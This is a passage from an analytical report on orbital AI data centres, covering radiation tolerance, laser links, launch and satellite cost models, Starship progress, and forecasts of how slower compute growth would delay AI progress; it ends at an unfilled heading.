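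Agüera y Arcas and colleagues exposed a working Google Trillium TPU and its host server to a beam of 67 MeV protons. They expected a TPU shielded by the equivalent of 10 millimetres of aluminium to receive about 150 rad a year in orbit (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The high-bandwidth memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rad. The other parts kept working up to the highest dose tested, 15,000 rad, which was tried on a single chip. Accumulated radiation damage should therefore not stop a well-shielded TPU within five years.

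This result depends heavily on shielding. Turyshev puts the five-year dose behind a few millimetres of aluminium at about 5,000 rad in a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 kilometres, well above the level at which the memory Google tested began to behave irregularly. Ten millimetres of aluminium weighs 27 kilograms per square metre, which is light enough to surround one compact rack but too heavy for chips spread over thousands of panels. The combined panel has only 3 millimetres of polyethylene above its chips, about a tenth of that weight per square metre. It would also orbit at 1,000 kilometres, where the radiation is stronger.

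Bit flips are the bigger problem for training. In the tests, the TPU made about one undetected error per 17 rad, which would be about nine per chip per year in orbit. For a chip answering one request a second, that is roughly one error in 3 million answers. Google therefore expects little trouble with inference. Memory errors that the chip detected but could not correct occurred about once per 44 rad.

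At these rates, a training run on 100,000 chips would have about 100 undetected errors an hour and an uncorrectable memory error every minute and a half. Many flipped bits would be harmless, and developers already save copies of a model during training so they can restart after a fault. But a wrong number can spread to every chip when the chips combine their results. Google's researchers say the effect on training still needs study. Their tests covered only one type of chip and only protons, so the results provide little evidence about the rarer, heavier particles in cosmic rays or about Nvidia's hardware. *The heart of Starmind* reports that Nvidia has built recovery from bit flips into Kyber Galaxy.

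### Repairs

Technicians replace failed chips on the ground. In orbit, Google's researchers say the simplest solution is to launch spare chips. If a satellite started with 72 GPUs and 5% failed each year, about 56 would still be working after five years. The operator could route work around failed GPUs, but a failed pump or power converter could disable the whole satellite.

Turyshev calculates the effect of losing whole satellites. If a fleet loses a share λ of its working satellites each year and nobody replaces them, the share of its planned computing that it delivers over T years is

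(1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT)

At a loss rate of 10% a year, an average of 79% of the original computing capacity is available over five years, and at 20% a year the average is 63%. Turyshev chose both rates as illustrations, and companies will have to fly full racks for several years before anyone can measure the actual rates.

### Links within, between and below the satellites

Electrical links connect the GPUs inside a satellite, as in a rack on the ground, but data has to travel between satellites by laser. Starlink's lasers carry about 100 gigabits per second over distances of up to 5,400 kilometres. Google's researchers think a large training cluster needs about 10 terabits per second on each link, a hundred times as much.

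Distance is the main obstacle to linking satellites by laser, because the beam spreads out as it travels. After 5,000 kilometres, the beam from a 10-centimetre telescope is at least 190 metres wide, and the receiving telescope catches only a tiny part of it. Standard data centre equipment can send 24 colours of light down one beam, each carrying 400 gigabits per second, but it needs hundreds of times more light than long-distance satellite links usually receive. Google therefore wants to fly its 81 satellites in a cluster, with neighbouring satellites 100 to 200 metres apart.

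Gravity mostly keeps the satellites together. Each follows a slightly different orbit, but all the orbits have the same period, and the formation changes shape twice per orbit without dispersing. Small adjustments should correct the remaining drift. On a laboratory bench, the researchers sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction over a short distance. This showed that the equipment can send light through open air, but they have not shown that it can hit a moving satellite.

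SpaceX now has a similar idea, although early accounts of AI1 placed the satellites too far apart to share work effectively. In October it described clusters of about ten satellites with roughly 10 terabits per second of capacity inside each cluster, according to ETN's Finnish report *Muskin hullussa visiossa AI-datakeskukset kommunikoivat 10 terabitin laserlinkeillä*.

Links to the ground are slower because clouds block lasers and a satellite is only sometimes above a ground station. In Turyshev's example, a 200-gigabit laser is in view of one of four stations for 20% of the time, at least one station has clear sky 94% of the time, and 70% of the capacity is usable:

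200 × 0.20 × 0.94 × 0.70 ≈ 26 gigabits per second on average

This data rate is ample for text. A rack that produces 400,000 tokens a second and reads eight times as many would exchange about 0.1 gigabits per second, at four bytes per token. Uploading a new 500-gigabyte model would take two and a half minutes. Video and large scientific datasets would be harder to transfer. AI1 would send its results through Starlink, which avoids waiting for a ground station to come into range but uses some of that network's capacity.

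### Why inference fits better than training

One satellite can handle an inference request from start to finish if the model fits in its memory. Kimi K2.6, for example, takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits easily in a rack of 72 GPUs. If a satellite fails, users lose only the requests it was working on, and another satellite can restart them. A short signal delay matters little when an answer takes several seconds to generate. Developers could also use the satellites to generate synthetic training data, since that work also consists of separate requests.

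A large training run cannot be divided as easily, because the racks have to average their changes to the model after each batch of text. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) compares 8,000 racks in a data centre on the ground with 8,000 satellites, with each group using about a gigawatt. The satellites are a few hundred metres apart and are linked by laser only to their nearest neighbours, so data has to pass through many satellites to cross the group.

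For a model with a trillion parameters and a batch of a million tokens, van Berkel estimates that the chips do 500,000 useful operations for every byte that has to cross from one half of the network to the other. Multiplying this by the network's capacity gives the fastest possible training speed:

| Network | Capacity between halves (terabytes per second) | Fastest training (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
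| On the ground | 28,800 | 2 × 10²¹ (limited by the chips) |
| Satellites in a flat grid, 100-gigabit lasers | 2.25 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Satellites in a cube, 100-gigabit lasers | 10 | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Satellites in a cube, 10-terabit lasers | 1,000 | 5 × 10²⁰ |

With Starlink's lasers, the satellites would train at least 400 times more slowly than the data centre. With Google's faster links, they would train four times more slowly, but common methods of averaging send the data across the network several times, which would slow training further. Van Berkel concludes that cost-effective frontier training in orbit is not credible within two or three years and that even ten years looks optimistic.

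This comparison underestimates the satellites because it assumes too small a batch. A million tokens shared among 8,000 satellites is only 125 tokens each, less than a page of text. A developer with a cluster that large would want a much bigger batch, and ten times as many tokens would allow training ten times as fast on the same network. Beyond a certain size, however, a bigger batch teaches the model little more. Van Berkel sees no obvious alternative to averaging across all the racks at every step, but Google's researchers point to work on training methods that need less communication.

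Not every important training run needs a gigawatt. If a Kyber Galaxy satellite counts as 610 to 910 H100e, then 24 to 36 of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilisation. One of SpaceX's ten-satellite clusters would take seven to eleven months. Training a model of recent frontier size in orbit therefore looks possible if the fast links work and bit flips are manageable. But frontier runs keep growing, and by the time such clusters fly, leading developers will probably need far more chips than ten satellites can carry.

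### Debris, astronomy and re-entry

*The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026) cites an estimate of more than a million pieces of debris 1 to 10 centimetres across in low orbits. They can hit a satellite at about 10 kilometres per second, a speed at which a one-kilogram object carries as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT. In a tight formation, fragments from one collision could hit neighbouring satellites within moments. Debris also stays in orbit longer at higher altitudes, where the air is thinner.

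Marcy warns that orbital data centres would shine 100 times brighter than the brightest stars, but he is describing single structures four kilometres across, far larger than anything SpaceX or Google has proposed. By the same method, AI1 would be roughly two magnitudes brighter than a Starlink V2 mini, because its solar panels would have six to ten times the area. That is bright enough to see without a telescope under a dark sky. Satellites in dawn-dusk orbits would be visible for about an hour and a half after sunset and again before sunrise. Van Berkel notes that Starlink satellites also leak radio noise that telescopes can detect. Starmind could add to it.

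The satellites would have to come down unless regulators let SpaceX move them elsewhere. Replacing a million satellites of 2 to 4 tons every five years would send 400,000 to 800,000 tons a year into the atmosphere. Van Berkel describes a simulation by American government scientists in which only 10,000 tons a year left enough aluminium oxide particles to change temperatures in the upper atmosphere by up to 1.5 °C.

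## Could computing in orbit cost less than computing on the ground?

At today's launch prices, computing in orbit costs far more than computing on the ground. If SpaceX's Starship rocket becomes cheap enough, the costs could become equal some time in the 2030s, and orbit could perhaps become cheaper. The possible saving is limited because the chips are the largest expense in both places, and moving them to orbit saves only the cost of housing and powering them on the ground.

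### What orbit can save

A gigawatt of IT power on the ground costs $8.4 billion a year, including $1.56 billion for construction and $0.59 billion for electricity. An orbital data centre avoids both costs, so it would save at most $2.15 billion a year, about a quarter of the total, even if satellites and launches were free.

To compare this saving with the price of a satellite, it has to become a sum that an operator could spend at the start. Satellites of this kind should last about five years, roughly as long as the servers inside them, so Epoch AI's capital recovery factor for servers, 0.24, suits both:

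$2.15 billion ÷ 0.24 ≈ $9.0 billion

An operator can therefore spend about $9 billion per gigawatt, or $9,000 per kilowatt, on satellites and launch before orbit costs more than the ground. Van Berkel estimates that staff, maintenance, taxes and land on the ground cost another $0.25–0.4 billion a year, which would add $1.0–1.7 billion to the budget, though the satellites' ground stations and flight controllers would use up some of it.

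### The launch bill

The cost of launching a gigawatt is

specific mass (kg per kW) × launch price ($ per kg) × 1,000,000 kW

Van Berkel uses Musk's figure of 10 kg per kW and a future launch price of $200 per kilogram, which puts the cost of launching one gigawatt of capacity at $2 billion. At 45 kg per kW, near the middle of Turyshev's range, and $1,500 per kilogram, the launch would cost about $68 billion. That is nearly twice the price of a data centre on the ground, including its chips.

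| Specific mass | $100 per kg | $200 per kg | $1,500 per kg | $3,600 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg per kW (Musk's target) | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $15 billion | $36 billion |
| 18 kg per kW (AI1 at average load) | $1.8 billion | $3.6 billion | $27 billion | $65 billion |
| 45 kg per kW (Turyshev's mid-range) | $4.5 billion | $9.0 billion | $68 billion | $162 billion |

Sources differ about which column matches current launch costs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use $3,600 per kilogram for SpaceX's Falcon 9, while the consultancy Bain & Company uses about $600 for the same rocket. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, gives roughly $1,500 as today's cost.

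Much of this gap is probably SpaceX's profit margin. Google's researchers cite estimates that the margin is as high as 75%, which would put SpaceX's own cost at about $900 per kilogram. SpaceX can launch its own satellites at cost, while Google or Starcloud would pay the market price. But even at Bain's $600 per kilogram, launching satellites as heavy as AI1 would cost $10.8 billion per gigawatt, more than the whole budget.

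### The break-even price

The operator also has to build the satellites and allow for failures. Forethought estimates from Meta's experience with a cluster of 16,384 H100s that 9% of chips fail each year. At that rate, an orbital data centre with no repairs would lose 38% of its chips over five years, so Forethought adds 38% to the cost of launch and of all hardware except the chips.

That probably overstates the penalty. The loss reaches 38% only at the end of the fifth year, and averages about 20% over the whole period. Starting with 25% more hardware would deliver the same total amount of computing. This reduces the budget from $9,000 to $7,200 per kilowatt, and the break-even launch price is then

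$7,200 ÷ specific mass − cost of building each kilogram of satellite

| Specific mass | Satellite costs $100 per kg to build | $300 per kg | $500 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg per kW | $620 per kg | $420 per kg | $220 per kg |
| 18 kg per kW | $300 per kg | $100 per kg | None |
| 45 kg per kW | $60 per kg | None | None |

"None" means that orbit would cost more even if launches were free. The building costs exclude the chips.

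Nobody outside SpaceX knows which column applies to AI1. Forethought puts the cost of replacing an existing satellite in the low millions of dollars. If a 575-kilogram Starlink costs $1 million to build, that is about $1,700 per kilogram, far above any figure in the table. A computing satellite should cost less per kilogram, since much of its mass is solar panel and radiator rather than antennas and radio equipment. It would still have to be several times cheaper than Starlink to reach the table's figures, a condition left out of studies that discuss only the launch price.

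### Google's forecast of $200 per kilogram

Google's case for orbit rests on a simpler comparison. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues took the mass and estimated solar power of a Starlink V2 mini and spread the launch cost over five years:

575 kg × $200 ÷ 28 kW ÷ 5 years ≈ $820 per kilowatt per year

By one estimate, launching power capacity into orbit would cost $810 per kilowatt per year, which falls within the $570 to $3,000 that American data centres pay for electricity. The top of that range assumes a price of 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI's average price and usage give $590, so at a typical American site the launch alone would cost over a third more than the electricity.

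The comparison understates the cost of computing in orbit because it leaves out the cost of making the satellite and the extra weight of a server rack and its radiators. It also understates the cost on the ground by leaving out buildings and cooling plant, which cost well over twice as much as the electricity. Google's researchers present the result as a check on whether launch costs rule the idea out, not as a full economic analysis.

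They reached $200 by extending a learning curve. SpaceX's lowest price per kilogram has fallen about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubled. They started from the introduction of the Falcon Heavy rocket, when the price was about $1,800 and the total about 400 tonnes:

price = $1,800 × 0.8ⁿ, where n is the number of doublings since then

The launch price would fall to $200 after almost ten doublings. To get there, SpaceX would have to launch another 370,000 tonnes, or about 180 Starship flights a year for ten years, each carrying 200 tonnes. If it launched about 70% less mass, the price would still fall to around $300, and launched power would cost $1,200 per kilowatt per year.

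The paper acknowledges that its curve depends heavily on the starting point. SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes by March 2026, more than four doublings past that point, so the curve gives a current price of about $700 per kilogram. Falcon 9 customers pay about five times that. If the curve instead started from 7,400 tonnes and today's price of $3,600, SpaceX would need to launch almost 60 million tonnes to reach $200. The cost of building, refuelling and refurbishing a Starship is a better guide to future prices.

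### What Starship could cost, and where it stands

Starship has two stages, the Super Heavy booster and an upper stage, Ship, which continues to orbit. SpaceX wants to catch both with mechanical arms on the launch tower and fly them again. Forethought assumes the pair costs $90 million to build and up to $5 million per flight to operate.

| Flights per booster | Flights per Ship | Payload (tonnes) | Cost to SpaceX per kg |
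|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200 | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | 180 | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | 150 | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | 150 | $51 |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | $19 |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a similar calculation and got about $460 without reuse and $60 or less with ten flights per component. Falcon 9 boosters typically fly about 15 times, and the record is 33, so ten flights is a reasonable target by that standard. But SpaceX discards Falcon 9's upper stage after each launch. Ship has to return from orbital speed, which heats its underside to more than 1,400 °C, and Musk has called a reusable heat shield the biggest problem left to solve.

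Starship has made quick progress since Forethought published its analysis in May 2026. It first reached orbit on September 28 and did so again on November 13. The November flight lasted 22 and a half hours and ended with the launch tower catching a returning Ship, the upper stage, for the first time (Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower*, 2026). The booster ended its return burn early after a low-fuel alarm, and SpaceX lost it in the Gulf of Mexico (IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*). SpaceX had earlier caught three boosters and reused two, but those were the first version of the design (Dinner's *SpaceX launches Starship on 22-hour Flight 15 test*, 2026). SpaceX has yet to recover a booster of the current, third version.

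No Ship has flown twice, so nobody knows how much work one needs between flights. According to TuttoTech's *Starship Flight 16 potrebbe arrivare il 16 dicembre* (2026), the next test is expected to use a new Ship and a new booster. It will not happen before December 16 and could slip into 2027.

Starship's assumed payload capacity is also unproven. Each of the two orbital flights carried 26 Starlink V3 satellites. Van Berkel lists these at 2 tonnes each, so the load was about 52 tonnes, a third of what Forethought assumes for a reusable Starship. SpaceX may have chosen a light load for a test, but if 52 tonnes were the limit, ten flights per stage would lower the cost only to about $270 per kilogram instead of $93.

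Other companies will pay more for launches than SpaceX does. Google's researchers estimate that customers would pay just under $250 per kilogram if each component flies ten times and SpaceX's margin matches the highest current estimate. Competition could lower that price, but not soon. Forethought expects China's Long March 9 no earlier than 2030. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tonnes and has no reusable upper stage.

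### Why the cost models disagree

Forethought priced six ways of running a gigawatt of computing for five years. Each estimate includes $25.6 billion of computing hardware. The model spreads the cost of buildings and other infrastructure on the ground over 20 years and assumes satellites are replaced after five.

| Scenario | Total over five years | Total without computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
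| Ground, grid connection | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, on-site solar and gas | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Ground, off-grid with full battery backup | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

Forethought concludes that computing in orbit would cost about the same as on the ground if launch cost around $100 per kilogram. But that scenario also assumes equipment 17% lighter than on the ground, and the $50 scenario assumes equipment 54% lighter. A company with cheap launches but heavier satellites would have higher costs than the table shows.

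Turyshev puts the cost of infrastructure on the ground at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. To match that, a satellite with a mass of 40 kg per kilowatt could cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch. Epoch AI's construction cost of $12,000 per kilowatt, near the bottom of his range, would put the limit at $300 per kilogram. Every $1,000 per kilowatt that the operator spends on ground links and operations lowers the limit by $25 per kilogram.

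In a later paper, described by Universe Today, Turyshev found that computing in orbit would cost 19–29% more than on the ground even if launch cost $100 per kilogram. The costs would be equal if electricity on the ground cost about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, about three times the industrial price in Texas. At the same launch price, Forethought estimates that computing in orbit would cost 7% less than in a data centre on the grid.

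So the disagreement must come mostly from what the satellite weighs, what it costs to make and how often the operator replaces it, rather than from the price of launch. At $100 per kilogram, even satellites of 45 kg per kW would cost only $4.5 billion per gigawatt to launch, or 12% of Forethought's total for the ground.

Turyshev's later paper assumes that operators replace the computing hardware every four years because newer chips do much more work, while solar panels improve slowly. If robots could swap the servers and keep the panels, the operator would launch 43% less mass than if it replaced whole satellites. But the cost of each calculation would fall by only 10%, because most of the money goes on new processors and memory.

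Replacing only the AI chips costs 15% more than replacing all the computing hardware, and the resulting system does 17% less computing because the old memory and network connections limit the new chips.

Turyshev's earlier paper includes a harsher penalty for ageing chips. If 10% of satellites fail each year, that alone multiplies the cost of computing over five years by 1.27. If the best chips on the ground also improve by 20% a year, and the model discounts the satellites' output to match, the factor rises to 1.93. Most of that increase should not count against orbit, since chips on the ground fall behind at the same rate. The extra cost in orbit comes from the months between making a satellite and switching it on, and from discarding panels that still work.

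| Study | Launch price per kg | Specific mass (kg per kW) | Cost of building the satellite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | $200 | 21, per kW of solar power | Left out | Launch costs about as much as electricity |
| Van Berkel | $200 | 10 | Left out | Launch costs $2 billion per gigawatt |
| Forethought | $50–250 | About 41 in its slow scenario, 15 in its fast one | Included | Parity near $100 per kg |
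| Turyshev, earlier paper | Whatever breaks even | 40 | Included | Launch and building must total $250–1,000 per kg |
| Turyshev, later paper | $100 | – | Included | Orbit costs 19–29% more |
| Bain & Company | $600 today | About 23 | Included | Orbit costs about 50% more today |

Some of the specific masses in the table follow from each study's projected number of flights. In Forethought's slow scenario, for example, launching 4 gigawatts takes 1,095 flights, which works out to 41 kg per kW if each flight carries 150 tonnes.

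Bain thinks computing in orbit could match the cost of computing on the ground by the mid-2030s if launch falls to $50–100 per kilogram and server racks weigh half as much. Its estimate of what orbit costs today looks too low. At the public Falcon 9 price, launching 23 kg per kW would alone cost more than $80 billion per gigawatt, over twice the price of a finished data centre on the ground.

All these comparisons also assume that a chip does as much useful work in orbit as on the ground. That is plausible for inference, but van Berkel roughly estimates that slow links between satellites would make frontier training more than a hundred times as expensive. If so, no realistic fall in launch prices could make up the difference.

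### How many flights a gigawatt needs

With 100 tonnes on each Starship, the number of flights depends mainly on the mass of the satellites:

| Specific mass | Flights to launch one gigawatt | Flights per week to do it in a year | Flights per week to replace it every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg per kW | 100 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 18 kg per kW | 180 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 45 kg per kW | 450 | 8.7 | 1.7 |

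Turyshev's estimate for upkeep is higher, at 12,000 tonnes launched a year, or about 2.3 Starship flights a week. Carrying that mass on Falcon 9 would take 10 to 13 flights a week, while SpaceX averaged about three in 2025.

A mature Starship could therefore easily keep one gigawatt of computing in orbit, but it could not compete with the whole industry on the ground. To launch 25 gigawatts a year, the most that memory production can support through 2027, SpaceX would need 4,500 flights a year with satellites like AI1, or about 12 a day.

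The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, sets a more immediate limit. Forethought reports that FAA site approvals allow 145 Starship launches a year. If each flight carried 100 tonnes of AI1 satellites and nothing else, those launches could add about 0.8 gigawatts. The FAA is studying up to 100 launches a year at Starbase in Texas, according to Tesla Mag's *Starship vol 16* (2026), and has completed an environmental review for 44 a year from a pad in Florida. It has not announced a Starship licence for Florida.

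Forethought outlines two timetables. In the slow one, Starship becomes rapidly reusable in mid-2030, and 18 vehicles, each flying every six days, launch about 4 gigawatts in 2031. In the fast one, that happens in 2027, SpaceX has at least 48 Starships by early 2028, and the fleet flies more than 10,000 times in a year. In that case, up to 100 gigawatts would be running in orbit by the end of 2030.

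The fast timetable looks unachievable. It needs about 70 times as many launches as the FAA's approvals allow. Each Starship would have to fly about once a day, while SpaceX's fastest turnaround for a Falcon 9 booster is nine days. The timetable would also require about four years of the world's AI memory supply at the 2027 limit. Forethought itself expects orbit to hold no meaningful share of AI computing before 2030, unless AI transforms the economy first.

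### The best case for orbit

The strongest argument for orbit is speed. At the price Google is paying SpaceX, about $4.50 per H100e-hour, a gigawatt of GB200s would earn about $47 billion a year. A company with the chips but no electricity could launch them on satellites as heavy as AI1 for $27 billion, at today's $1,500 per kilogram, and recover that launch cost within a year. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, it hardly matters that power on the ground is cheap.

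This argument only works if chips are sitting unused for lack of power, which is most likely between 2028 and 2030. Otherwise, each chip sent into orbit is one fewer on the ground. SpaceX's first AI1 launches are due in 2027 or 2028, so the company would have to go from prototypes to mass production very quickly to help much in that period.

SpaceX is good at mass production. It launched about 2,500 Starlinks in 2025, and a factory that makes thousands of identical satellites can improve the design with each batch, while builders on the ground have to adapt to every site. Google's researchers note that solar panels have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of production for over 40 years. But a gigawatt would take more than 8,000 AI1 satellites at average load, over three times the number of Starlinks launched in 2025, and each would be several times heavier than a V2 mini. Forethought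 notes that no production line exists yet for this kind of data centre hardware.

Data centres in orbit also need fewer permits. A satellite operator deals with a few federal agencies instead of seeking local approval for every new site, and one approval can cover thousands of satellites. The current US administration has told those agencies to speed up launch reviews. But an operator that depends on so few regulators is vulnerable if one of them reverses its position, and dozens of launches a day would also provoke opposition.

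SpaceX may have reasons to build data centres in orbit even at a loss. Forethought expects it to be the only company with cheap heavy launches for several years, long enough to claim orbits and establish its design before rivals arrive. Some customers might also pay extra for security, since no intruder or disloyal employee can physically reach a server in orbit to copy a model. However, a satellite is easy to find, and a hostile state could destroy it.

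In the long run, the case for orbit depends on growing demand for computing. Forethought estimates that a solar panel in a dawn-dusk orbit produces three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on the ground. Google's researchers think the dawn-dusk band has room for terawatts of computing, many times what the world's AI data centres use today. If demand keeps growing, land and grid connections could become more expensive and the public less tolerant of data centres on the ground, while satellites get cheaper. Forethought finds it credible that much, or even most, of the computing power added in the 2030s will go into orbit.

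Forethought's cost table gives a reason to doubt that scarcity on the ground will force data centres into orbit. A data centre powered only by its own solar panels and batteries costs $42.5 billion over five years, only 13% more than one with a grid connection. It needs no gas turbines and no place in the queue for a transmission line. As long as developers can find enough sunny land and batteries, that is roughly the most they would have to pay because of a grid power shortage, so a data centre in orbit would have to cost less than that to compete.

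## How much would slower compute growth delay AI progress?

Slower growth in computing power would probably delay distant AI milestones by years, but near-term ones by much less. The leading developers' computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. Several forecasters expect that rate to fall before 2030, because larger projects take longer to build and these developers will eventually use most of the world's AI chips.

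### Lead times

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that each larger investment in computing power runs into an obstacle that takes longer to remove.

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
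| Upgrade a fab substantially | About $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge fab | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth the size of a recent frontier run, needs about 1,000 H100s for less than two months, and a developer can rent that many at a few days' notice. Upgrading a chip factory takes longer because it depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Engineers then have to install them and raise the share of chips that work.

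Investors' caution adds to the delay. A thousandfold expansion would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows how much revenue the resulting models would generate. Epoch AI therefore expects investors to fund perhaps a tenfold increase and see how much the new models bring in before deciding on the next one. Each round takes longer as the projects grow. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

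OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing power when Epoch AI made this argument, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI added a year of lead time for each tenfold increase and let the delays accumulate, which moved the date to about 2035. In the same article, Epoch AI also mentions a lead time of eight months per tenfold increase and says four months is plausible, so a five-year delay could easily be too long.

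Spending has since sped up. OpenAI planned to spend three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025, and developers have signed multi-year contracts without waiting to see what each generation of models earned. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so investors also learned about returns sooner than Epoch AI's argument assumes. Higher revenue does not, however, shorten the time needed to build a chip factory.

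### How long a training run can last

Developers have also made training runs bigger by letting them run for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the computing power used for frontier training runs has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020. It would have grown 3.2-fold a year if every run had lasted the same time. On current trends, runs would last a year by around March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030.

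Epoch AI thinks training runs much longer than a year are unlikely, because a rival that starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. It earlier estimated that the longest sensible run was six months, using aggressive assumptions about how fast chips and methods improve.

A developer that can't lengthen its training runs can still use more chips for each one. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have needed only 1–3% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, so the fleet could have handled a much larger run in the same time. Training can also be split across several clusters, as it was for models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. The limit on duration will therefore probably not hold back frontier runs much by itself, but bigger runs would leave fewer chips for experiments and customers.

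### Running out of other people's chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025, so they still have headroom to grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips. If they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's stock triples, their share after t years is

20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. The world's stock has recently grown more slowly, 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, which would use up the headroom sooner:

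| Years from the start | Share if the world's stock grows 3-fold a year | Share if it grows 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 31% |
| 2 | 36% | 47% |
| 3 | 47% | 73% |
| 4 | 63% | More than exists |
| 5 | 84% | – |

The five leading developers compete for the same chips, and together they had 38–51% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If each quadrupled its computing power every year while the world's stock tripled, they would need every AI chip in the world by some point between spring 2028 and spring 2029. They would slow down before then, because the owners of recommendation systems and other profitable software would keep some chips for themselves.

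OpenAI's plans already imply slightly slower growth. OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year in 2024 and 2025.

Once the headroom is gone, the leading developers can grow only as fast as world supply. How much this matters depends on whether spending keeps rising:

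| What sets the pace | Growth per year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers' recent growth | 4× | 1.7 years |
| World supply, as in 2025 | 3× | 2.1 years |
| World supply, year to mid-2026 | 2.6× | 2.4 years |
| Better chips only, with flat spending | About 1.5× | 5.7 years |

If AI developers could no longer increase their share of the world's chips, each tenfold increase in compute would take less than a year longer. If spending stopped growing, it would take four years longer, so investors' willingness to keep raising spending matters far more than developers' share of the chips.

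### A warning from 2022

Earlier predictions of a slowdown have a poor record. In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that growth in AI's use of computing power could not last and that a slowdown "may have already begun". It cited the expense of training, the limited supply of AI chips, and the congestion that very large models caused in data traffic between processors.

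CSET noted that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much computing power as a well-known model from 2012, which works out to growth of about 5.3-fold a year. Growth since 2020 has been only slightly slower, at 4.8-fold a year.

Higher spending is the main reason the slowdown did not happen. ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, showed that large models could attract hundreds of millions of users, so companies became willing to pay for training runs that had looked unaffordable. Their orders led chip makers to expand, and sales of AI computing power grew about sixfold in 2023. Engineers also learned to run far more chips together. Developers trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 chips in 2022 and the next generation of models on about 100,000 faster ones in 2024.

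AI companies had more room to expand in 2022 than they do now, because their spending was small relative to the economy and they used only a small fraction of the world's advanced wafers. By 2026 the capital expenditure of five American companies equalled 2.3% of American GDP, so another increase on the same scale would be much harder to pay for.

### Nesov's long slowdown

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, estimated that the raw speed of the largest training systems would grow 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Cheaper computing accounted for about 1.4-fold a year and bigger budgets for the rest. On this trend, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov doubted that anyone would pay $770 billion unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

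If budgets stayed flat, compute growth would slow to 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would be about 2,000 times faster in 2028 than in 2022, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Nesov's hardware forecast was accurate. Nesov predicted that OpenAI's Abilene site would have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, and the site's estimated computing power in late November equals about 400,000 GB200s. The financial forecast now looks too pessimistic. Nesov called a $140 billion system "borderline plausible", but five companies spent $230 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A single $770 billion system would still be very hard to finance, so financing will still become a limit, but later than Nesov forecast.

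Growth in the slow phase may also be faster than Nesov calculated. A commenter on the essay, who started from chip production instead of budgets, expected growth of about 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22. Nvidia could also cut its profit margins, though Nesov replied that this would save at most 2.8 years, and only once.

Nesov also expected developers to run short of training text. Many frontier models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. They need less arithmetic, but more text for each parameter they use. A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 or 2029 might need 1,400 trillion tokens, while two models released in 2025 were trained on 36 and 40 trillion. Repeating text about five times does little harm, and up to 15 repetitions are still somewhat useful. Developers could therefore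 reach 1,400 trillion tokens by using 100 trillion about 14 times, but probably with poorer results.

Nesov's last doubt has held up least well. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding answers that a program can check. Early experiments suggested that this mostly brought out abilities the original model already had, because the original did better than the trained version when both were given enough attempts at a problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* has since found that progress has sped up in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

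### The forecast behind AI 2027

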